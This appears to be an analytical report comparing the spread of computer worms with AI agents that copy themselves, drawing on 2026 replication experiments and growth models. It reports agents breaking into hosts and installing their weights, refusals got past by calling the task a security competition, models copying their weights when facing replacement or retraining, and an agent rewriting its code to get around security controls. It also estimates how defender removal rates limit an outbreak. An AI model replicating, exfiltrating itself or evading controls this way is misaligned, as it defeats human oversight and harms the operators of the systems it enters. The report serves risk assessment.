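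Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reconstructs the main loop of the 1988 Morris worm. Each copy guessed passwords, paused for 30 seconds, guessed again, attacked until it got into one host, and then waited two minutes. After its first victim, a copy therefore needed at least two and a half minutes for each new one. In practice the spread was much slower. The worm ran at Cornell at about 17:00 Eastern time on 2 November, reached Stanford by 21:00 and Berkeley just after 22:00, and got to Purdue at about 04:00. Nobody counted infected hosts hour by hour, but if the outbreak grew from one copy to a peak of about 4,000 in about 12 hours, it doubled roughly once an hour on average.

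The worm's mechanism for stopping copies from piling up on one machine worked badly. When two copies met, one was supposed to quit, but it kept guessing passwords for some time first. One copy in seven skipped the check for other copies. New copies also had no record of where their parent had been, so they kept attacking the parent's machine. At the University of Utah, the main computer science machine was infected at 20:49 Pacific time. Its load, normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour, was 5 after half an hour and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later it had reached its limit of 100 running processes and was unusable. An administrator killed the copies, but within 21 minutes reinfection had pushed the load to 27.

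In *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Eichin and Rochlis (1989) argue that reinfection was critical to the worm's failure because overloaded machines drew attention to it. They add that a machine with several copies would have spread the worm faster, since each copy tried hosts in a different order. Reinfection probably helped the worm at first and then overloaded the machines it ran on.

### Mirai's passwords

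Mirai infected home routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by logging in with default passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. An infected device sent short probes to random addresses without waiting for each reply before sending the next. When an address answered, the device tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. If a login worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate loader program installed the malware.

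*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that Mirai doubled every 75 minutes, while the 2003 worm Blaster doubled every nine. The paper offers three possible reasons for the slow growth: weak devices on slow connections, random guessing of logins, or a bottleneck in the loader. The first two have some support. Most devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes a second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate. And if a device accepted only one of Mirai's 62 logins, ten random picks would include it 16% of the time, so Mirai would need about six encounters to get in.

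Mirai spread much faster at first, and much more slowly later, than the 75-minute doubling time implies. Antonakakis and colleagues also report that 834 devices were scanning within the first minute, 11,000 were infected within ten minutes, and 64,500 within 20 hours. Mirai therefore doubled about every two and a half minutes between the first minute and the tenth, then only two and a half times over the rest of the 20 hours. The 75-minute figure probably comes from assuming steady growth from one device to 64,500, which takes 16 doublings in 20 hours, or one every 75 minutes.

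A single address scanned the internet for about two hours, and Mirai appeared 40 minutes after the scan ended. The operators may have used the scan to collect working logins and then infected those devices in one batch. This would explain why Mirai spread quickly at first and much more slowly afterwards.

Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It reached its peak of 600,000 in late November, after a variant added an attack on a flaw in home routers. The new attack increased the number of devices that Mirai could infect.

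### WannaCry, NotPetya and company networks

WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing, trying both random internet addresses and machines on the local network. Common estimates are that it infected more than 200,000 machines, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a total alone. The total also doesn't show how many machines the worm could have reached, because a researcher triggered its kill switch on the first day.

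NotPetya followed in June and could exploit the same flaw, but did so mostly as a fallback. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis* (2017) says it first tried several other ways of spreading to a host and exploited the flaw only if they all failed. It targeted many hosts in parallel.

NotPetya spread mainly by stealing login credentials from the infected machine's memory and using them with ordinary administration tools. According to Microsoft, this worked so well because people often log in with administrator rights and stay logged in on several machines, so credentials stolen from one machine are likely to open others. Patching the shared flaw did not stop this method. NotPetya also had little need to guess addresses, because it could get them from the local network's configuration records.

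NotPetya could move quickly within a company but needed a way into each one. *Petya weren't expecting this* (Kelley, 2017) reports that Microsoft traced one entry route to the updater of MEDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Many companies ran the updater, so the attackers could start inside many networks at once. Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya, then observed infections in 64 other countries. Security software may have blocked the worm on some of the machines that encountered it, and the count covers only machines that Microsoft could observe.

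MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, records that NotPetya encrypted disk structures that a machine needs to start, and scheduled a restart for one hour after infection. Each copy therefore probably had about an hour to spread, and its reproduction number was the number of machines it could infect in that hour.

### Comparing the outbreaks

| Outbreak | Doubling time | Hosts reached | Time to saturation | What limited it |
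|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Not measured, roughly an hour | 3,000–6,000 | Perhaps 12 hours | Slow search for logins, then overloaded hosts |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Over 90% in 10 minutes | Bandwidth |
| Witty, 2004 | About 4 minutes (calculated) | About 12,000 | 45–75 minutes | Few vulnerable hosts |
| Mirai, 2016 | 75 minutes (average over 20 hours) | 64,500 in 20 hours, 600,000 at peak | Weeks | Weak devices, password guessing, possibly the loader |
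| WannaCry, 2017 | No reliable figure | Over 200,000 (common estimate) | Stopped early | Hosts with one flaw, then the kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Not measured | Over 12,500 encounters in Ukraine alone | Not measured | Entry into each network, reach of stolen logins, one hour per copy |

Slammer spread faster than Code Red mostly because it did not have to wait for replies. That alone does not make a worm fast. Witty did not wait for replies either, yet it took 30 times as long as Slammer to double. Mirai's probes also did not wait, but Mirai then had to log in and install itself, and those steps need replies. A worm's speed therefore depends on the slowest step in the whole cycle, from finding a host to starting a copy there.

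The density of targets matters as much as the number of tries. With 75,000 targets and its highest average scanning rate, Witty would have doubled every 41 seconds, nearly five times as long as Slammer took. Its hosts also had slower connections. Nicholas Weaver, who helped reconstruct Witty, was therefore only partly right when he told eWeek that it could have spread as fast as Slammer if it had attacked more widely used software.

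The density of targets a worm meets depends on how it searches as well as on how many exist. One random address in 57,000 was vulnerable to Slammer, one in 12,000 to Code Red, and about one in a million to the Morris worm. But the Morris worm and NotPetya found addresses in local records, so they could direct nearly all their attempts at real machines. This let the Morris worm cross the country in a night even though each copy needed minutes per victim.

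A worm that starts from many machines saves time. Starting with n copies instead of one skips log₂ n doublings, so a hundred copies save 6.6. That would have saved Slammer 56 seconds and Witty about half an hour. A program that doubles once a day would save almost a week. The evidence that such head starts shaped real outbreaks is mixed. Slammer did not need one, and Witty's apparent head start may be an artefact of the monitoring. Mirai and NotPetya are better examples. Starting from many machines also let NotPetya reach more companies, because it had to get inside a company before it could spread there.

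### The closest precedents for an AI agent

A replicating agent that reasons for minutes about each target, and then has to move gigabytes, has little in common with Slammer beyond copying itself. Unlike Slammer, it has to read a target's replies to carry out its attack. It could leave the search to an ordinary fast scanner, much as Mirai separated probing from logging in, and spend its time only on machines that answered. But each of those machines would still take minutes, so the agent needs a list with a high proportion of suitable machines to keep up a useful rate of growth.

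NotPetya is a closer match for an AI agent. It found its targets from the network it was in, tried stolen credentials before exploiting a software flaw, and had a fallback if one method failed. The Morris worm did much the same at a speed closer to an agent's. Both worms tried their methods in a fixed order, but an agent could devise a method its author never included.

Company networks also carry large files faster than the internet does. The 54-gigabyte model that takes 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second takes a little over seven minutes at one gigabit, a common speed inside offices, and 43 seconds at ten. If NotPetya had been that size, a copy sending at 100 megabits could not have sent itself even once within its hour. At one gigabit it could have sent itself eight times, but that would have left almost no time to break into other machines.

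The comparison fails for an agent that carries its own weights, because the agent needs a suitable GPU, while NotPetya could use nearly any Windows machine it could log in to. An office with a thousand PCs might have had a thousand possible hosts for NotPetya but only three for the agent. Mirai's loader may be the better precedent for an agent that relies on a few strong machines, since a shared server that every new infection has to pass through can slow the whole outbreak.

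### What the monitors missed

The best figures on how fast worms spread come from network telescopes, which are monitored blocks of unused addresses like the one that recorded Code Red. NotPetya took its targets from local networks, so network telescopes could not record its spread.

Even for scanning worms, the measurements were imperfect. Errors in Slammer's random number generator kept many copies from trying the monitored addresses, so Moore and colleagues could not count infected hosts accurately in the first minutes. Witty's traffic overwhelmed the telescopes, which lost about 30% of the packets. Kumar and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a total of about 4 million packets a second, while Shannon and Moore give more than 11 million at the peak. The number of machines Witty infected is also uncertain. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the security company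 F-Secure, considered 12,000 too low because some machines crashed almost at once and others sat behind firewalls that could have hidden their traffic. The post also mentions unconfirmed reports of fairly large infections inside companies.

The most precise doubling times therefore come from the noisiest worms, and the outbreaks that most resemble a replicating agent have no measured doubling time. A quiet worm might leave no record. Moore and colleagues estimate that if Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

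## How AI agents copied themselves in experiments

Researchers have used purpose-built laboratories to measure how often replicating agents succeed at each step of the cycle. The results are easy to misread because the teams counted different things as a successful copy.

### Separate skills and whole copies

Early tests broke self-copying into smaller tasks. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models in April 2025 on 86 of these tasks, grouped into 20 families. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep running there.

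Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. This is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds on average once in 15 tries has about even odds of succeeding at least once in ten.

AISI concludes only that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate. A model that can do them all might still fail to complete them in sequence. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time gets through all eight only 43% of the time.

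In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could make complete copies of themselves. In the second study, they reported that 11 of 32 systems could. Air and colleagues note that one fairly small model in that work, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts with a simple harness. But the agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to, so it did not have to break in, and the copies did not make more copies.

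### Three laboratories in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research added the break-in. They gave the agent a starting server and one target. In most runs, these were two containers (isolated compartments) on the same physical machine. The target ran a web application with a single, easy flaw planted in it, and the application also held login details for the server it ran on. The researchers named the target in a prompt and told the agent to break in, get the login details and install a full copy of the model and harness. The agent had to find the flaw and work out how to move the files. With the open-weight models, one agent broke in and then started a second agent to do the copying, because a single long session could exceed the amount of text the model could take in.

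Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested whether an agent could spread through a whole network. They simulated a company network with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, either a publicly documented software bug or a common weakness such as a default password. The agent started from one machine and ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated this 15 times.

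Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU. Models of this size tend to repeat attacks that have already failed and to lose track of passwords they have found, so the researchers used a harness to compensate. It split each attack into eight phases, kept a record of findings, supplied technical guidance when needed, and made the agent change its approach after repeated failures.

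Both teams relied on data-centre GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap household devices instead. They tested separately whether such devices can run a useful model, whether a small model can set itself up on one, and whether an agent can spread through a group of them.

### Breaking in and setting up

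Air and colleagues counted a copy as successful when the newly installed model answered requests. These are their results for the first target:

| Model | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72.5% |
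| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Since the closed models could not copy their own weights, the researchers put the files of Qwen3.5-122B on the starting machine for them to install. The 81% is therefore Opus 4.6's success rate at installing Qwen. The Qwen copy has to make the next attack, and Qwen produced a working copy in only 19% of its own runs. Air and colleagues treat the closed models' results as an estimate of what open-weight models could reach as they catch up.

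Excluding refusals raises the success rates considerably for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs. The rates without refusals are the relevant ones when an attacker deliberately releases an open-weight model, because the attacker can train the refusals away or reword the request. Someone misusing a closed model can only reword the request, and the developer may notice.

The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both scored 33%, in 36 and 48 runs respectively, so each model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is much too large to be due to chance.

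That jump came entirely from the second half of the task, getting a working model onto the target. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but almost never got a working model onto it. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working model onto the target in 29. Qwen3.6-27B was weaker at breaking in, taking control in 28 of 48 runs. It moved the weights across in 27 of those 28 but got the model running in only 16.

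Most runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B failed at the handover between the two agents. The model took control of the target in 30 runs, started the second agent in 15 and produced nine working copies. Air and colleagues attributed most failures after the handover to transfers that timed out and sessions that exceeded the model's input limit. Better software around the same model could probably prevent some of these failures.

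Guan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their agent identified the target's flaw in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit a host succeeded. Once it had control of a host, it installed and launched a copy 88% of the time, so about two in five exploitation attempts led to a new copy. In two-thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent found the flaw and picked a suitable method but wrote attack code that did not work. In another quarter, it recognised the type of weakness but could not locate it on the machine.

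Most of the contrast comes from how the researchers set up the experiments. Air and colleagues used easy targets and general-purpose harnesses, which left the installation to the model. The Toronto agent faced a wider range of flaws, but it had ready-made tools to package its code, install what the code needed and launch a new copy. Guan and colleagues added these tools because the model kept making syntax errors when it did this work itself. The model took over only when the tools failed on an unusual system, so their 88% measures the tools as much as the model. An attacker can write such tools once and give them to every copy, so installation may soon stop being the hard part.

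The Toronto agent also attacked three hosts whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%, better than its overall rate. For two of the flaws, it needed a single document of published instructions, which the researchers supplied. The result therefore shows that the agent could use new information, but not that it would have found the information without help.

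### Where the copy does its thinking

The 88% covers only the harness. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated companies at once, so every copy in the main runs sent its requests to one shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network. Five of the 33 machines represented hosts with a GPU. When the agent took over one of these, it launched additional copies, as it would if it had gained computing power, but did not install a model there.

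In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the Toronto agent copied its files, got the model running and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). This rate is the closer equivalent to Air and colleagues' count of working copies, although the Toronto agent had its installation tools and the Palisade agents did not.

Guan and colleagues argue that the pool did not inflate the number of hosts reached, because their agent falls back on an earlier GPU host when a new one fails. That argument holds only while some earlier GPU host keeps running. In an average run the agent spread to 20.4 hosts, and at most five of those could have run a model of their own. Guan and colleagues accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker with one GPU, whose copies would have to queue for it.

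Zhou and Freeman tested how well a copy could manage without a GPU. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Each box has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so each ran one piece. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes 21 minutes, and the Toronto agent needed hundreds of replies for each target. Losing one box would presumably also stop the model until another took over its piece.

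Hardware worth about $825 can run a model roughly the size of one that copied itself in the Palisade tests, but very slowly. A smaller model would be faster but less capable. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters worked out how to get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them, which is consistent with the *RepliBench* results.

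### From one copy to the next

A worm's copies must be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues tested this by saving a machine's state after a successful copy, then launching an attack from that state on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each hop would complete all three about once in 900 tries. A real agent could try again after failing, so one with enough time would succeed far more often.

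The agent took full control of the target in 64% of runs at the first hop and about 95% at the second and third, so the copies don't seem to have got worse at attacking. But once it had control, its success at copying itself fell from 30% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 7% at the third. The weights were the same at every hop, but the later agents started from machines that an earlier agent had set up with its own choice of file locations and start-up scripts. That could have made the model files harder to move and restart. The targets also changed between hops, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

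In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent at each new hop. Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the copying agent started its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in two of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in one of 16. Air and colleagues call these rates close to the ordinary first-hop rates, but the larger model's rate was 6%, compared with 19% for its ordinary first hop. With so few successes, the true difference could be anything from very small to very large.

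In their best-known result, the researchers used rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine, with one prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian machine. Each target had a different flaw, and the only information the prompt gave about the later targets was a name that always led to the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

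This shows that a copy on distant hardware can continue unaided, but it does not give a success rate. The model succeeded against the first target in 33% of attempts. At that rate, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, if the later hops were no harder.

In most successful runs, the agent sent the weights directly from the machine it was on. In some, it worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public model library, and downloaded the weights from there, though nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did this most often. This method requires sending very little data from the original machine, so a defender watching there for large outgoing files would see nothing unusual.

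The Toronto runs went further than three hops, with chains of up to seven generations. On average, the agent gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and spread to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Guan and colleagues describe the 23.1 hosts as 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70%. The higher percentage comes from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the agent identified.

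An agent that failed more often than it succeeded could still take over most of the hosts because its copies made repeated attempts. When one copy gave up on a host, another could try it later with a fresh line of reasoning. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per host would take over 82% of hosts. In practice, about ten of the 33 hosts had still not been taken over after a week of attempts, so some hosts were much harder to take over than the average rate suggests.

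The copies also coordinated with each other, unlike Code Red's. A new copy received a list of the remaining targets, and each copy reserved a host before attacking it so that two did not waste time on the same one. The copies shared every password they found. The agent could enter some hosts only with a password stored on another machine, so those hosts became easier to take over as it spread.

Despite this cooperation, the number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly at first and then more slowly, reaching half the network after about five days. The simple worm models predict exponential early growth. The shared GPU pool may partly explain the difference, because if it was already busy, ten copies would have made no more attempts an hour than five. The network was also very small, and the easy hosts were probably infected first. Linear growth across 33 hosts is therefore weak evidence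 about how such an agent would spread on a network with thousands of suitable machines.

Zhou and Freeman built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. They placed an agent on one and gave it the task of spreading to the rest and setting up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to over 95%.

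Another of their results has no parallel among ordinary worms. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In the Palisade hops, by contrast, setup became less reliable from one generation to the next. The notes presumably keep a copy from repeating its predecessor's mistakes, which should help most when the next device resembles the last. The 84% is the best result among later generations, so it may overstate the lasting gain.

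An ordinary worm's R only goes down as it runs out of hosts, but an agent that learns could start with an R below 1 and rise above it if its copies survive long enough. Removing the first few copies would also destroy what they had learned, unless they had stored their notes elsewhere.

### What the test conditions made easy

Outside experts have objected most to how weakly defended the targets were. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said the environments in the Palisade tests were "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He saw value in the research but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

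Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets had no intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests, and that real web applications rarely hold login details for the server they run on. They argue that hacking ability is advancing separately and that their main contribution concerns the copying that follows a break-in. That is a fair defence of the copying results. But an agent has to break in before it can copy itself, so their success rates for the whole process can't be applied to defended servers.

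Guan and colleagues tested a wider range of flaws, but their network also favored the agent, because every host was vulnerable and could reach every other, and no software was looking for intruders. They argue that these conditions limit what the experiment shows about finding rare targets or evading defenders, but do not affect the central finding that such an agent can sustain itself. They are right about that finding, but the agent's success rate depends heavily on how many hosts are vulnerable. If only one host in ten had a flaw that the agent could exploit, the success rate per attempt would fall from 44% to about 4%, and the agent would spend most of its time on machines it could never take over.

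On the other hand, the researchers left out anything that would have helped the Toronto agent hide, so it made no effort to avoid leaving traces. These included regular connections on unusual ports and the same passwords on many hosts. A criminal version would probably leave fewer traces. Because the experiment had neither defenders nor concealment, it gives little evidence about whether attackers or defenders would gain more if both were added.

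Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized the Anthropic study more sharply. Nolan quotes his complaints that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline suggested. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the criticism that the model controlling the spread did not run on the devices.

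Saxton quotes the researchers' own caveats, which overlap with these complaints. They describe the results as an upper bound, because the test left a debugging port open without authentication, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They forecast that if small models keep improving at their past rate, those models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon after.

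The open port is the least serious criticism, because Mirai's success with default passwords makes weak access a realistic assumption for cheap devices, if not for all of them. The location of the controlling model matters much more. If a program needs a large model elsewhere to guide it, defenders can shut off that model, and the small models the program installs cannot yet take over. Opus 4.6 installing Qwen has the same problem. Of the 2026 results, the Palisade runs with Qwen come closest to self-replication in the strict sense, because Qwen both did the copying and was the model copied.

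Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers it unfeasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate, given the resources it needs. This argument is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one GPU.

### Whether an agent would try

In all these experiments, people told the agent to spread. Kurtzer's objection to such instructions doesn't apply to a deliberate release, where the attacker would give the same instructions. But it does rule out treating the results as evidence that models want to escape. The experiments measured whether agents could spread, and different tests are needed to find out whether they are inclined to.

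Air and colleagues collect several of those tests, which had mixed results. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of computers and came under operational pressure. In another, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a newer model would replace them. Researchers also trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then took the opportunity to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

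These attempts happened in situations that the researchers had designed to provoke them. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not have a lasting motive to replicate. They worry that this could change as developers train models to pursue long tasks, because an agent that survives and keeps its resources is more likely to finish them.

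Refusals show some inclination against self-copying, but not a reliable one. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. It often objected to unauthorised access, but the researchers could get past this by describing the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation. Each copy passes its prompt to the next, so a single refusal can end a chain of copies.

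Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first listed autonomous replication as a capability that would trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 to a reason for further checks, and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Neither policy applies to open-weight models from other companies.

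Agents under test have also reached machines outside the laboratory. AInauten's *Anthropic says three Claude models reached real-world systems during cyber tests* reports that the models gained unauthorised access during pre-release security tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The incidents were break-ins, not replication, but they show that a test network can fail to contain an agent.

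Guan and colleagues' agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers therefore placed every network restriction in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the agent could not change it, and blocked all outgoing traffic by default. They also confirmed each infection by probing the host directly instead of trusting the agent's logs.

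## Estimating how fast and how far an agent could spread

The laboratory experiments measured single hops and small networks. An estimate for the wider internet has to combine those measurements with quantities nobody has measured, such as how many machines an agent could both break into and run a model on. Depending on the values assumed for those quantities, the same formula can predict an outbreak that doubles every hour or one that dies out.

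### A formula for early growth

Four quantities set the pace while hosts are still plentiful:

- a is the number of attempts that a copy makes per day. An attempt includes studying the host, breaking in, transferring the model and setting it up. If all of that takes T days, a = 1/T.
- f is the share of attempted hosts that are suitable, meaning that they have a weakness the agent can exploit and hardware that can run the model.
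- p is the chance that an attempt on a suitable host produces a working copy.
- δ is the removal rate, as in the SIS model.

In the time that one attempt takes, each copy adds fp new copies on average, so the total grows by a factor of 1 + fp. After t days, N₀ initial copies have become

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + fp)^(t/T) × e^(−δt)

The growth rate and doubling time are therefore

r = ln(1 + fp)/T − δ

doubling time = ln 2 / r

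When fp is small, ln(1 + fp) is close to fp and the growth rate is close to afp − δ. This matches the early growth rate in the SIS model with K = afp, so R is roughly afp/δ. The outbreak stops growing if defenders remove half of the copies in the time it would otherwise take their number to double.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and that a copy keeps attacking after it has reproduced.

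### Starting from the 54-minute hop

Each hop in Palisade's chain took about 54 minutes, so each copy could make 13.4 attempts in 12 hours. If every attempt succeeds, one copy becomes about 11,000 in that time. If a third succeed, as Qwen3.6-27B's did against the first target, one copy becomes about 47.

Both totals assume that every copy keeps attacking after it reproduces, which Palisade did not test. In its chain, each copy attacked one machine, so three hops left four copies running instead of the eight that doubling would have produced. The Toronto agent's copies did keep attacking after they reproduced, so the assumption is reasonable, but nobody has shown copies doing this at a pace of one hop an hour.

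The totals also depend heavily on how long each hop takes. Air and colleagues say a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt succeeds, 60-minute hops produce about 4,000 copies in 12 hours, and 30-minute hops produce about 17 million. The doubling time is more useful because it changes only by a factor of two across that range.

Cybersecurity experts quoted by Live Science consider the size of the model files the biggest practical obstacle. File size slows the spread mainly on slow connections. At 100 megabits per second, sending a 54-gigabyte model takes longer than an entire hop took for Palisade. Between well-connected servers, the transfer takes less than half of the hop's time.

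### When most targets are unsuitable

In the Palisade tests, f was 1 because the researchers made sure every target had a flaw and could run the model. Outside the laboratory, f would be far lower. Air and colleagues say that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they did not test how well an agent could find the ones that do.

In the table, each attempt still takes 54 minutes and succeeds one-third of the time, but f is lower. The removal rate, δ, is based on the median of 10 days that Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders delete a copy as soon as they detect it, δ is about 7% a day.

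| Share of attempted hosts that are suitable | Doubling time with no removal | Doubling time with removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours | 129 |
| 10% | 19 hours | 21 hours | 13 |
| 1% | 7.8 days | 35 days | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 78 days | Shrinks | 0.13 |

If removing a copy takes 10 days, removal barely slows an agent that finds suitable hosts easily. It nearly stops the spread when only one in 100 attempted hosts is suitable, and the outbreak dies out when fewer than about one in 130 is.

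These figures are too kind to defenders in one respect, because they charge the agent 54 minutes for every unsuitable host. An agent that notices sooner that a host is useless can move on. If it rejects an unsuitable host in s minutes, the average time between attempts on suitable ones is

54 + s(1/f − 1) minutes

If f is 0.1% and each rejection takes one minute, the doubling time without removal drops from 78 days to 42 hours. If each rejection takes one second, it drops to under three hours.

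An ordinary scanner can check an address in a second, but it detects only what the host exposes publicly. It may identify the software without showing whether the owner has patched it, and it usually can't detect whether the machine has a GPU. The agent would have to investigate the machines that pass the scan itself. So f should be the share of those machines that are suitable, which could be much higher than the share across the whole internet.

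Retries complicate p in a similar way. They raise the share of hosts that the agent eventually takes over, as they did in the Toronto runs, but each one uses another attempt. The agent's speed depends on p per attempt while fresh targets are plentiful, but once they run short, how far it spreads depends on the success rate per host.

### Three published projections

Palisade's simulator reportedly produces about 13,000 copies in 12 hours with unlimited targets and no defence. That takes 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. Unlimited targets keep f at its starting value, and no defence sets δ to zero. The other inputs must also favour the agent. The result fits 54-minute attempts that nearly always succeed, or 30-minute attempts that succeed about half the time. It is best read as an upper limit for agents on data-centre GPUs with easy targets, since Qwen's measured success rate and 54-minute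 attempts would produce only a few dozen copies.

Zhou and Freeman expect a much slower agent, with a doubling time of days, because they assume much weaker hardware. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of their study, the delay comes from setting up a model on each new host. The researchers combined the speed of real TV boxes with the computing that setup requires, and estimated that the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on one new host, 31 to 57 times as long as a whole Palisade hop.

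The tests with inherited notes had setup success rates of 45% to 84%. At those rates, the formula gives doubling times of 1.3 to 4 days, which agrees with Nolan's "every few days". The calculation leaves out the time to find a device, break in and transfer the files. It also assumes that every device is suitable, as in the eight-device test, for which 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) reports 39 successful installations and one failure. Real devices would be harder to enter than devices with an open debugging port, so a doubling time of days is closer to the fast end of the plausible range than to the middle.

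The third projection, from *AgentWorm*, estimates how a self-copying prompt, rather than a self-copying model, would spread among 40,000 running copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each infected agent contacts five peers per interaction cycle and infects between 40% and 84% of them, depending on the language model they use. People clean 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, but a cleaned agent can be infected again. At the 84% rate, the infection approaches its maximum in seven or eight cycles. *AgentWorm* elsewhere gives a figure of about five, but growth by a factor of 5.2 per cycle would turn one infection into only about 3,800 in five cycles, less than a tenth of the population.

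The paper multiplies five peers by the success rate to get what it calls R₀, which is between 2.0 and 4.2. This figure counts only the new infections in one cycle, whereas the standard R₀ counts them over the whole time an agent stays infected. If people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so the standard R₀ would be about 40 to 84. The paper also gives a separate threshold that includes recovery, with values of 21 to 32. These are lower because the paper first converts the cycles into continuous rates.

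The label matters because the paper treats any value above 1 as guaranteeing an outbreak. If each infected agent infects two others per cycle and people then clean 70% of all infected agents, each original infection becomes three and then falls to an average of 0.9, so the outbreak shrinks. An agent that infects only one other every two cycles can still sustain an outbreak if it stays infected for 20 cycles.

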